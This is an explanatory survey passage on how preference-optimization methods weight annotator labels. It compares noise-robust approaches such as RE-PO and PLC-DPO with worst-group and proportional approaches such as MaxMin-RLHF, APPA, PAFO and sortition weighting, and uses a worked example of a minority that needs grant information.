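Suppose in the grant example the current model favours A with an $h$ of 1.0 and an earlier copy favours it with an $h$ of 0.4. With the paper's settings for its smaller image model ($\rho = 15$ and $k = 10$), each label for B weighs about 0.36 and each label for A almost 1. The labels for A and B then count as about 80 to 7. The method also requires a larger margin for labels with a low $u$, which strengthens the majority's labels further.

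Zhang and colleagues point out that when $u$ is large, at least one of its two factors must be large. One large factor doesn't guarantee a large $u$, because the product is small whenever the other factor is close enough to zero. If both copies favoured A with an $h$ of exactly 1.0, $s$ would be zero and the labels for B would regain their full weight. The method therefore reduces a dissenting label's weight most while the model's prediction for that pair is still changing.

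#### The flip experiments

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues reversed random labels in Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of image preferences, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older open image model, on the altered data. They scored its images with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people like. Before preference training, SD1.5 scored −0.15.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
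|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO degrades less than ordinary DPO as the flip rate rises, but most of its lead exists before any labels are deliberately flipped. It is 0.27 ahead on the original data and 0.34 ahead at a flip rate of 20%. (The paper's text gives the gain on the original data as 0.21, which doesn't match its table.) On SDXL, a larger image model, the gain on the original data was only 0.08.

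Zhang and colleagues conclude from the gains on real data that the data already contains many minority samples. That may be true, but they didn't identify those samples or ask annotators about them. The gains also depend heavily on the formula for the weight. Replacing $u$ with its square root cut the score on the original data from 0.43 to 0.21, and a weight based on the sigmoid function scored 0.07, which is worse than ordinary DPO.

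The reversed labels in the flip experiments didn't reflect anyone's preferences, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random flips are "intrinsically different" from real minority samples. Random flips are unrelated to what the images show, so a model that has learned the general pattern has a good chance of identifying them. If someone always prefers flat, hand-drawn images, their labels follow a pattern of their own. The model might learn that pattern or the weights might suppress it, and an experiment with random flips can't show which.

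ImageReward and the paper's three other automatic scorers are also poor measures of whether a minority has lost anything. Each gives an image a single number that predicts how much people in general will like it, and that number can't reflect that seven people out of 25 preferred the other image. If Adaptive-DPO removed every niche taste from the model, the model's scores might well rise. To detect the loss, researchers would have to evaluate the images by the dissenters' preferences.

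One of the paper's comparisons relies even more on these scorers. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the dataset by a vote among the original annotator and the four scorers, so the scorers could outvote the annotator. Ordinary DPO on the relabelled data scored 0.32 on ImageReward, which was one of the four scorers.

### RE-PO and the honest dissenter

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) can use annotators' identities. It assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference and that annotator $k$ reports it with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability. The model can therefore represent an honest annotator who wants something different from the majority only as an unreliable reporter of the shared preference.

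The method estimates reliabilities by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability $w$ that a label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the current model assigns to the annotator's choice. The method then sets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels and trains the model. A label counts with weight $w$ in its recorded direction and $1-w$ in the opposite direction, so a label with $w$ below one half pushes the model away from the annotator's choice. Cao and colleagues start every reliability at 0.9 and update the estimates gradually, in small batches.

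Consider one of the twenty low-income annotators, who judges only questions about the grant and always chooses B. Suppose the model assigns B a probability of 20%. The formula multiplies the odds that the annotator is reliable, which start at 9 to 1, by the model's odds for their choice, which are 1 to 4. The odds that the label is correct are therefore 2.25 to 1, so $w$ is 69%, which becomes the annotator's new reliability. Each further full round divides the odds by four again, so $w$ falls to 36%, 12% and then 3%.

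After the second round, the annotator's labels for B push the model towards A. Eventually all twenty count almost entirely as labels for A. This is worse for the minority than deleting their labels, because the labels now support the opposite view. In real training this shift would happen faster, since the model's probability for B would also fall.

Labels for B can keep much more weight if they come from an annotator who usually agrees with everyone else. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 95% to this annotator's choices on other questions and stays at 20% for B. If fewer than about 24% of the annotator's labels dissent, the estimated reliability rises to 100% and the labels for B regain full weight. If half dissent, the estimated reliability settles at about 64% and each label for B has a $w$ of 31%.

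This protection disappears if the model becomes more confident in A. Once it gives B only a 2% chance, even an annotator who dissents on a tenth of questions ends up with a reliability of 91% and a $w$ of 18% for those dissents. RE-PO can therefore protect an annotator with one unusual view for a while, but it penalises someone who disagrees with the majority on many questions, as an annotator from another culture might.

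Most of the paper's experiments used data without annotator identities, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one person. In that case, the final split depends on the starting reliability. Repeating the two steps on the grant pair alone leads the model to an 85-15 split if the starting reliability is 0.9 and to about 81-19 if it is 0.99, and both results fit the labels equally well.

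Cao and colleagues evaluated RE-PO with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against reference answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. When they used MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 36.7% to 41.1%.

On MultiPref, most annotators' estimated reliability was close to 1, but some had much lower values, regardless of the starting value. Cao and colleagues describe these annotators as noisy. Their labels were inconsistent with the model's predictions, but the same would be true of careful annotators with consistently different preferences, and the paper reports no check of whether these annotators were careless or had different preferences. This matters especially for MultiPref because *Diverging Preferences* attributes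 most of the dataset's disagreement to personal preference.

In a separate test, Cao and colleagues added random errors to simulated annotators' labels, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. This is evidence that the method can detect carelessness, but it doesn't show whether the method can tell a careless annotator from one who sincerely disagrees.

### PLC-DPO and RW-DPO

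Two methods published in the second half of 2026 work on individual labels and don't need annotator identities. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is effectively a tie. The method subtracts the running average from each label's margin and divides the result by the typical spread. A high value gives more weight to the ordinary loss, a low value to the reversed loss, and a value near zero to a loss that discourages a strong preference between the two replies.

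The tie option suits annotators who had no preference and chose because the interface required it. But the method compares margins with the average, so a label that matches the model's ranking can still count as suspicious if its margin is smaller than usual.

Cho and colleagues compared several methods with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average. RE-PO won 49.2%, which suggests that the gains Cao and colleagues found don't carry over to every setting.

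When researchers flipped 20% of the labels, PLC-DPO gave the reversed loss an average weight of 0.473 on the flipped labels and 0.197 on the others. The unflipped labels were four times as numerous, so they received about 62% of the total weight on the reversed loss. Some of them may have been errors in the original data. A separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in a held-out set without injected flips, but this doesn't show that the annotators made mistakes.

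The weight on the tie option changes little when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, it averaged 8.1% when annotators were unanimous and 9.0% when they were divided. The method therefore treats a pair on which people want different things almost like one on which everyone agrees.

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, is more selective. Every label starts with a weight of 1, which falls only if the model contradicts the label by more than a cutoff set relative to the spread of margins in the data. Some settings allow the weight to reach zero, and the method then treats the label as reversed. In the language-model experiments, flagged labels kept weights above one half, so they still pushed the model in their recorded direction.

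Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether the flags were correct. In a simulation where flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, 91% of flagged labels had been flipped. With the language model, RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the intact ones, so only 24% to 50% of the flagged labels had been flipped, depending on the flip rate.

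RW-DPO still improved the model, winning 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. PLC-DPO did about as well, at 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. But Luo and colleagues found that in these runs PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict, so a higher win rate isn't good evidence that a method has found the errors. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels, so part of the benefit may come from weakening labels in general.

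Better training can't fully solve the detection problem when each pair has one label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a detector that knows the true margin $d$ is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. The grant pair has a margin of $\log 4$, so the detector would be wrong 20% of the time.

### The feedback loop

Adaptive-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO weight labels using the model's current predictions, then train the model on the weighted labels, so a small lead for one side can grow. In a simplified version, each label's weight is the probability the model assigns to it, and in every round the developer retrains the model until it matches the weighted labels.

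| Round | Weighted labels, A to B | Model's probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80 to 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 64 to 4 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 75.3 to 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 78.8 to 0.3 | 0.4% |

Each round multiplies the odds of A by four, although the annotators have supplied no new information. With a 51-49 split, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.04, but after 100 rounds the model's probability for B would still be below 2%. This shift happens in the fitted probabilities, before a low beta amplifies the majority's lead in the model's answers.

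The published methods don't follow this rule exactly, and several include safeguards. Cho and colleagues call the problem "self-confirmation". Their method, PLC-DPO, begins with ordinary DPO, phases in the corrections and applies them more strongly when one of the three possibilities clearly dominates. Without these precautions, its average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO. Extending the initial period from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the method ranked flipped labels above intact ones.

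These safeguards protect against unreliable predictions early in training, but they don't protect a minority, because a longer period of ordinary DPO gives the model more time to learn the majority's preference before its predictions affect the labels' weights. Cho and colleagues also report that PLC-DPO and an independent reward model tend to rate the same labels as unlikely. But two models trained on similar majorities could both rate a minority's labels that way.

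The loop can also work against the majority. Cao and colleagues concede that if the starting model is badly misaligned, RE-PO may assign high confidence to incorrect labels. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' proof that RW-DPO finds flipped labels requires the first round of ordinary DPO to point in roughly the right direction. They show that even a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips depend on a feature of the pairs.

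Suppose most of the annotators who judge pairs of long technical replies are in a hurry and choose the longer one. They may be a small part of the workforce, but they supply most of the labels on those pairs. The model learns to prefer length for those pairs, and the method then reduces the weight of labels from the few annotators who read both replies.

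## Weights that favour the worst-served group

Worst-group methods increase the weight of a group of labels that the model fits badly, treating the poor fit as evidence that the model underserves the annotators who gave them. Noise-robust methods instead treat a badly fitted label as evidence of annotator error.

### Why a fixed weight is fragile

A developer who knows which annotators belong to the minority could simply multiply each of their labels by a constant $w$. The labels for A then have a total weight of 80 and the labels for B a total weight of $20w$, so the margin in favour of A settles at $\log(4/w)$. If the reference model produces both replies equally often, the trained policy's odds are

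$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \left(\frac{4}{w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At a beta of 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the result changes abruptly near $w = 4$.

| Weight on each label for B | Odds at a beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 million to 1 for A |
| 2 | about 1,000 to 1 for A |
| 3 | about 18 to 1 for A |
| 4 | even |
| 5 | about 9 to 1 for B |
| 6 | about 58 to 1 for B |

Doubling the minority's weight still leaves reply B in only one answer in a thousand, while raising the weight from four to five makes the majority the neglected group. The developer must choose a weight between about 3.5 and 4.6 to keep each reply in at least a fifth of the answers.

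Chance alone makes that hard. Suppose exactly 20% of a large population prefers B, and the developer recruits 100 people from it. The panel could easily include 16 or 24 people who prefer B. With $w$ fixed at 4, a panel with 16 gives odds of 15 to 1 for A, and a panel with 24 gives 10 to 1 for B. The right weight also varies between questions. If ten members of the majority sided with the minority on another pair, a weight of 4 would give the minority's reply odds of 12 to 1.

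Adaptive weighting removes the need to guess the minority's weight. The weight rises while the minority's loss is higher than the majority's and falls once it is lower.

### Training for whichever group is worst off

MaxMin-RLHF uses the bluntest version of this rule. Since one reward model can't suit groups that want opposite things, Chakraborty and colleagues fit several. They repeatedly assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest joint probability to that person's labels, then refit each model on the annotators assigned to it. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to them. With 60 simulated annotators from two groups, every assignment was correct after the fourth round, though real people would probably be harder to separate.

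If $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, the policy's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In every round, the algorithm calculates the current policy's average score under each group's reward model, picks the group with the lowest average, and takes a reinforcement-learning step to raise that average. That group has a weight of 1 for the round, and all others have a weight of 0.

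The researchers tested the method on three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, first by one group's standard and then by the other's. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, groups 1:1 | Single reward model, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
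| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 model, the minority gains 10 to 15 percentage points and the majority loses nothing. But the annotators for MaxMin-RLHF seem to have come from the two groups in equal numbers, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. There, the minority gains 2 to 8 points and the majority 1 to 2. Differences of this size could be due to chance, since each test used only 50 prompts.

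In the experiment with film reviews, one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. Because a single review can satisfy both groups, the result doesn't show what happens when serving one group better means serving the other worse.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, without separate reward models. (They abbreviate their method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.) They minimise the highest group loss, which is equivalent to a game between the policy and a set of group weights:

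$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

$\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the labels from group $g$. At each step, the algorithm draws a label from the whole dataset, and if the label comes from group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, it updates that group's weight:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right)$$

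The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and changes the policy by an amount proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of labels and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often. In the grant example, it is 5 for the low-income group and 1.25 for everyone else.

The weights therefore follow each group's accumulated loss. On the grant pair, the gap between the two groups' losses equals the margin $m$ in favour of A, so each step multiplies the low-income group's weight, relative to the other group's, by $e^{\eta m}$ on average. If the margin stayed at 1 for 100 steps with a step size of 0.01, the relative weight would grow by a factor of about 2.7. The growth stops only when the margin reaches zero, where each group has half the total weight. For the grant pair, this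 is the same as a fixed weight of 4, but the algorithm reaches it without being given the size of the minority and lowers the weight again if it overshoots.

A margin of zero, however, only means that training has left the odds of A and B where they were in the reference model. If that model already produced A 99 times as often as B, the low-income students would still get B in only 1% of answers, even though both groups would have the same loss. The loss measures how far training has moved the policy toward or away from a group's preferred answer, regardless of where the policy started.

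Ramesh and colleagues also add a description of the group to the prompt, so the two groups' labels no longer conflict and the policy can learn to give A to one group and B to the other. The weights still matter because the policy can learn one group's preferences more slowly, for example if that group supplied fewer labels.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium when training changes only the model's last layer. At an equilibrium, neither the policy nor the set of weights can be improved while the other stays fixed. In experiments on public opinion data from different groups, they report better performance for the worst-performing groups and smaller gaps in loss than with non-robust training. They acknowledge that the objective may be overly conservative and could lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with the ordinary loss.

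### Keeping some weight on every group

MaxMin-RLHF ignores every group but one in each round. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) argue in *APPA* that this wastes information, and give every group a positive weight instead. Their method is also meant for groups that won't share their data. Each group receives the policy's answers, scores them locally between 0 and 1, and returns only the scores.

For each group, the method keeps a running record $h_g$ of its average score $\bar r_g$, and turns low records into high weights:

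$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g, \qquad \alpha_g \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-h_g}{0.1}\right)$$

If the high-income group's record is 0.9 and the low-income group's is 0.6, the low-income group has about 95% of the weight. If the records are 0.90 and 0.85, it has 62%. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the average of $\exp(\alpha_g r_g)$ over the groups, where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for that answer.

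When the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average. For each question it computes an index, $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. It switches if the index, averaged over questions, reaches 0.99, which happens when the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean. Srewa and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the adaptive weights active for most of training. But the index can be this high even when one group among many is badly served. If nine groups score every answer at 0.9 and the tenth scores every answer at about 0.61, the index is already 0.99, so the adaptive weights switch off.

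The experiments used survey questions with fixed answer options and three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. One task was to predict the distribution of a group's answers, and the other was to rank the options. The policy gave the same answer for all groups. The table shows the mean score across groups and then the worst-served group's score.

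| Model and task | Plain average | Worst group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, distribution, countries | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Gemma, ranking, countries | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Gemma, ranking, US groups | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| Llama, ranking, US groups | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |

The headline gain of "up to 28%" for the worst-served group appears to come from the second row, where APPA's score of 0.461 is 28% higher than the plain average's 0.359. The score for Gemma's worst-served group had fallen from 0.434 to 0.329 when the researchers fine-tuned the model on each question's most common answer. Further training with the plain average recovered part of that loss, while training with APPA raised the score above its starting point. In the third row, APPA raises the worst-served group's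 score by only 0.006 and lowers the mean by 0.015. In the last row, training on the worst group alone serves that group slightly better than APPA does.

APPA often beats plain averaging on the average score across groups, which is odd because plain averaging aims directly at that score. This suggests that the methods differed in how well training went as well as in how they divided influence between groups. The target answers were another model's estimates of what each group would say, so that model's errors also affect the scores.

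In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, that the minority should gain without any loss to the majority. Their reward model receives a user identifier and examples of the user's past choices, so it can score the same reply differently for different people. They first train it on everyone's labels, then fine-tune a copy on each minority group's labels to get a specialist for that group. A final model, the student, learns to reproduce the relevant specialist's margin on each pair while also learning from the original labels. The student doesn't need group membership after training.

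This procedure sets no explicit weights, but Zhao and colleagues show that it implies them. If the specialist's margin in favour of the annotator's choice is $m_g$ and the student's is $m_S$, the label's weight is

$$\frac{\sigma(m_g)-\sigma(m_S)}{1-\sigma(m_S)}$$

Suppose the specialist gives an annotator's choice a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%. The weight is then 0.75. It falls to 0.33 when the student reaches 85% and to zero when the student reaches 90%. The weight therefore depends on how far the student is behind the specialist, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' weights depend on the loss itself. A small group's total influence also remains proportional to its size, because the student's loss averages over all labels.

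The PAFO experiments used two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, the minority was made up of three preference types, each with 5% of users. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, first for the minority and then for the majority.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
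| Standard | 56.7, 87.9 | 31.5, 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3, 89.3 | 69.7, 78.4 |
| Personalised, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3, 90.1 | 72.7, 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7, 74.5 | 82.7, 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0, 91.1 | 74.5, 78.7 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the minority's 43-point gain over the standard model on DSP, but 38 of those points come from telling the model who the user is. PAFO adds about five points on each dataset without lowering the majority's score. Giving minority labels extra weight achieved most of the same gain, but it lowered the majority's score on DSP by two points. PAFO achieves only part of the improvement in predicting the minority that the specialists show is possible.

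### Keeping dissent but shrinking it

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) combines the two opposite views of a badly fitted label. The method, introduced in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and adapts it to one country at a time. The researchers used ratings from the PRISM dataset by participants in seven countries, excluding the US and the UK because they regarded them as the majority.

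The method first filters the country's labels. It keeps a label only if the global model gives the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold, such as 50%, so the labels that remain are mostly those on which the country opposes the global model. It then gives each remaining label the weight

$$W = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,(r_{\text{glo}}(y_w)-r_{\text{glo}}(y_l))/T}\right)$$

$r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's score and $T$ is a constant near 1 (Oh and colleagues call it beta). A label gets less weight the more strongly it opposes the global model. Suppose the global model reflects the 80-20 split in the grant example. The filter keeps a label for B, but with $T$ at 1 its weight is 0.25. If the global model gave B a probability of 2%, the weight would be 0.02.

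They reason that a small disagreement may reflect a subtle but real cultural difference, and that a large one is more likely to be an annotator's error. Some of their extreme cases do look like bad data, including a reply about cheesecake that ends in stray computer code. In another case, a South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty, and gave 85 to a reply that stated a number and 30 to one that said a precise number was difficult to provide. The global model favoured the evasive reply, which would reduce the label's weight to about a third, but the model may have been wrong.

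Oh and colleagues say they don't assume the global model is correct. But their second reason holds only if the model accurately predicts what people in the country would want on reflection. If its training data contained few Chileans, strong disagreement between the model and a Chilean participant is weak evidence of a mistake.

The adapted models were tested on all of a country's labels, and separately on those that contradict the global model. The global model scores zero on the contradicting labels by definition. The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries, with a small open reward model as the starting point.

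| Training | All labels | Labels that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All the country's labels, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| SCPO weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The weights alone remove about a third of the dissent that ordinary training would have learned. Adding the filter preserves more dissent, because it removes labels that agree with the global model and would otherwise outweigh the rest. The version with the best overall accuracy learns hardly more dissent than equal weighting. With a larger, newer reward model, weighting alone raised overall accuracy only from 62.9% to 63.0%, and adding the filter lowered it to 61.4%.

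Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on the contradicting labels can mean that the model has learned extreme or careless judgements. That is reasonable, but a low score can equally mean that the model has lost real differences, and these two accuracy figures don't show which explanation is correct.

### The maximin principle in Rawls and Sen

The principle behind worst-group training is maximin, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off fare under each. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. He argued that they would accept inequalities in income and wealth only if these benefited the least advantaged.

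Someone who didn't know whether they would need the grant would have good reason to choose reply B, because a student who doesn't need it gives up only a little general advice. But this choice doesn't require maximin, because total welfare also favours B if the grant matters enough to the twenty. If B is worth only twice as much to each of them as A is to each of the eighty, total welfare favours A. Maximin still favours B in that case, provided the low-income students are worse off than everyone else under either reply. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know which position they would occupy should maximise average welfare, and objected that maximin would deny many people large benefits to give the worst-off a tiny one.

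Rawls's argument doesn't transfer directly to training losses. He was concerned with a society's basic institutions, gave equal liberties priority, and measured advantage by goods such as income and opportunity rather than by how well people's preferences were satisfied. He also thought people should take responsibility for expensive tastes. A group of wealthy annotators with unusual views on poetry could have the highest loss in a dataset, but they wouldn't be the least advantaged in Rawls's sense. His principle supports helping the low-income students because they lack money for college, and the loss on their labels is at best a rough sign of that lack.

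Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, citing the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. Sen also formulated a refinement, usually called leximin, in which two arrangements that are equally good for the worst-off person are compared for the next worst-off, and so on. The training methods apply the rule to groups rather than individuals, so they don't protect an unhappy person in a contented group.

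Sen doubted that utility was the right thing to equalise, partly because deprivation can shape what people want. If low-income annotators chose A after giving up on college, a worst-group method would count them as well served.

### Small groups and vetoes

Maximin ignores the size of a group. If 99 annotators prefer A and one prefers B, and the developer treats that one as a group, the margin that minimises the highest loss is still zero. The dissenter can therefore veto any move towards A, but can't force the policy to give B more often than the reference model does. Annotators who enjoy replies that mock disabled people could use this veto to block training that would remove the mockery.

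A developer can reduce this power by setting a minimum group size, or by combining the worst group's loss with the ordinary average, which makes group size matter again. Suppose the worst group's loss makes up 40% of the objective and the average loss 60%. Twenty dissenters in a hundred are enough to hold the margin at zero, but a single dissenter leaves the odds at about 45 to 1 in favour of A when beta is 0.1. Without the dissenter's extra weight, the odds would be $99^{10}$ to 1.

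Neither measure deals with a large group that wants something harmful, so the developer has to exclude such preferences before choosing the weights.

### Carelessness that looks like neglect

No model can predict labels chosen at random, so careless annotators always have a high loss. Suppose 95 annotators prefer a correct reply to a wrong one, and five careless annotators choose at random. Ordinary training would fit a split of about 97 to 3 and produce the correct reply almost every time. The careless group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin between the two replies is zero. The worst-group objective therefore leaves the margin at zero, and the model doesn't learn the preference that the other 95 annotators share.

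The remedy is to measure a group's loss against the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group's labels. That minimum is 0.69 for the random group. It is close to zero for the low-income annotators, who consistently choose B, so almost all of their loss counts as neglect. With this correction, the margin on the correct reply rises to $\log 4$, which gives odds of about a million to 1 at a beta of 0.1. The margin on the grant pair stays at zero, so the minority is still protected.

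PAFO's implied weights work in a similar way. A specialist trained on random labels has nothing general to learn, so the student soon matches it and the weights shrink. But a specialist can also memorise its training labels, and would then appear to have learned something general that the student hasn't. The developer therefore has to estimate the lowest achievable loss on labels that the specialist wasn't trained on, and a small group may have too few labels to set some aside for this.

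### Comparing satisfaction between groups

To find the worst-served group, MaxMin-RLHF compares the average scores from the groups' reward models. But a Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between its scores, not their zero point, so the labels can't show which group's average is lower.

The choice of zero can decide the result. The table below uses the grant example, where B is worth 10 more than A to each low-income annotator and A is worth 1 more than B to everyone else. It shows how often a policy would have to give B to maximise the lower of the two averages, if there were no penalty for leaving the reference model.

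| Scores for the low-income group | Scores for everyone else | Share of answers that are B |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 10 | A = 1, B = 0 | 9% |
| A = 0, B = 1 (rescaled) | A = 1, B = 0 | 50% |
| A = −10, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | 100% |

The first and last rows contain the same differences. In the first, the low-income group benefits so much from B that giving B 9% of the time is enough to raise the group's average to everyone else's. In the last, going without information about the grant counts as a serious loss, so the group remains the worst-off until the policy always gives B.

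APPA limits every group's scores to the range from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't depend on arbitrary constants. But using a common range means assuming that full satisfaction means the same to every group, whether the question is about college or the length of a reply. Instead of reward scores, Ramesh and colleagues compare losses on labels, which are in the same unit for everyone. Labels don't record how much the annotator cared, so a developer who wants to protect people with more at stake needs outside evidence of the stakes, such as what a student could lose by not hearing about the grant.

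### Incentives to misreport

Maximin gives the most help to the group that seems to benefit least, so annotators can gain by understating their ratings, whereas under averaging they gain by exaggerating them. In the first row of the table, the policy gives B in 9% of answers. If the low-income annotators claimed that B was worth only 1 to them, that share would rise to 50%, and if they claimed 0.1, it would rise to 91%. The high-income annotators could respond by understating the value of A.

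Annotators who compare replies cannot report a value, but a group can still raise its loss by lying about questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose annotators judge the grant pair and a second pair, in which both groups prefer a correct reply to a wrong one. If everyone is honest, the model learns to give the correct reply, and the odds on the grant pair are even. If the low-income annotators instead label the second pair at random, their average loss rises and so does their group's weight. At a beta of 0.1, the odds on the grant pair move to about 66 to 1 in favour of B. The random labels do the low-income group little harm, because the odds on the second pair still favour the correct reply by about 4,400 to 1.

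The other group can do the same. If both label the second pair at random, the grant pair returns to even odds, and the model no longer learns to prefer the correct reply. Each group gains by lying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been honest.

Measuring each group's loss against the lowest achievable loss removes the advantage of lying in this example. If only the low-income annotators lied, the grant pair would end at about 3 to 1 in favour of A, so the lie would backfire. Another lie might still work. Developers can also keep the weighting rule secret, or include questions with known answers and discount annotators who get them wrong.

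How much this matters depends on who supplies the labels. Paid contractors rarely use the model they help train, so they have little reason to manipulate it. Customers who rate a chatbot's replies have a stake in the result, and so do political campaigns. A campaign could gain even more by getting its members recognised as a separate group, because maximin protects a small group as much as a large one.

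## Proportional representation and answers that depend on the user

Most of the methods described so far, including the worst-group ones, train a policy that treats everyone who types the same prompt alike. A "fair share" for the low-income group in the grant example could mean three things: low-income people supply 20% of the labels, reply B makes up 20% of the model's answers, or every low-income student gets B while everyone else gets A. Having low-income people supply 20% of the labels doesn't guarantee that B will make up 20% of the answers, and even if B does, the students who need it may not be the ones who see it.

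### A share of the labels

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to 1,394 participants in the PRISM dataset, with quotas that matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. From the lotteries that meet the quotas, the algorithm picks the one that maximizes the least likely annotator's chance of selection, then the next least likely annotator's, and so on.

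One version of the method, the Hard Panel, draws 145 people and trains only on their labels. The other, the Soft Panel, keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of being drawn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} q_i L_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the lottery selects annotator $i$, $L_i$ is the average loss on that person's labels, and $k$ is the size of the panel. Because $L_i$ is an average, people who label more don't count for more. The weights depend only on demographics and stay fixed during training. The Hard Panel's loss, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals the Soft Panel's loss.

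Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them against a 75-clause constitution, a list of rules that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the clauses and ranked the models' answers. At the largest model size, the Soft Panel won 52.0% of comparisons against a model trained on all the labels equally, and the Hard Panel won 61.8%. The Hard Panel also won 57.6% of comparisons against a model trained on PRISM's own representative US sample of 230 people.

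Better demographic balance can't fully explain these results, because the two panels aim at the same mix of people, yet the Hard Panel produced a much larger gain. The Hard Panel had only 5,737 preference pairs, against 57,750 for the full dataset, and the model saw each of them about 20 times. Sana and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. But they drew only one panel for the main experiments, so the choice of those 145 people may have affected the results.

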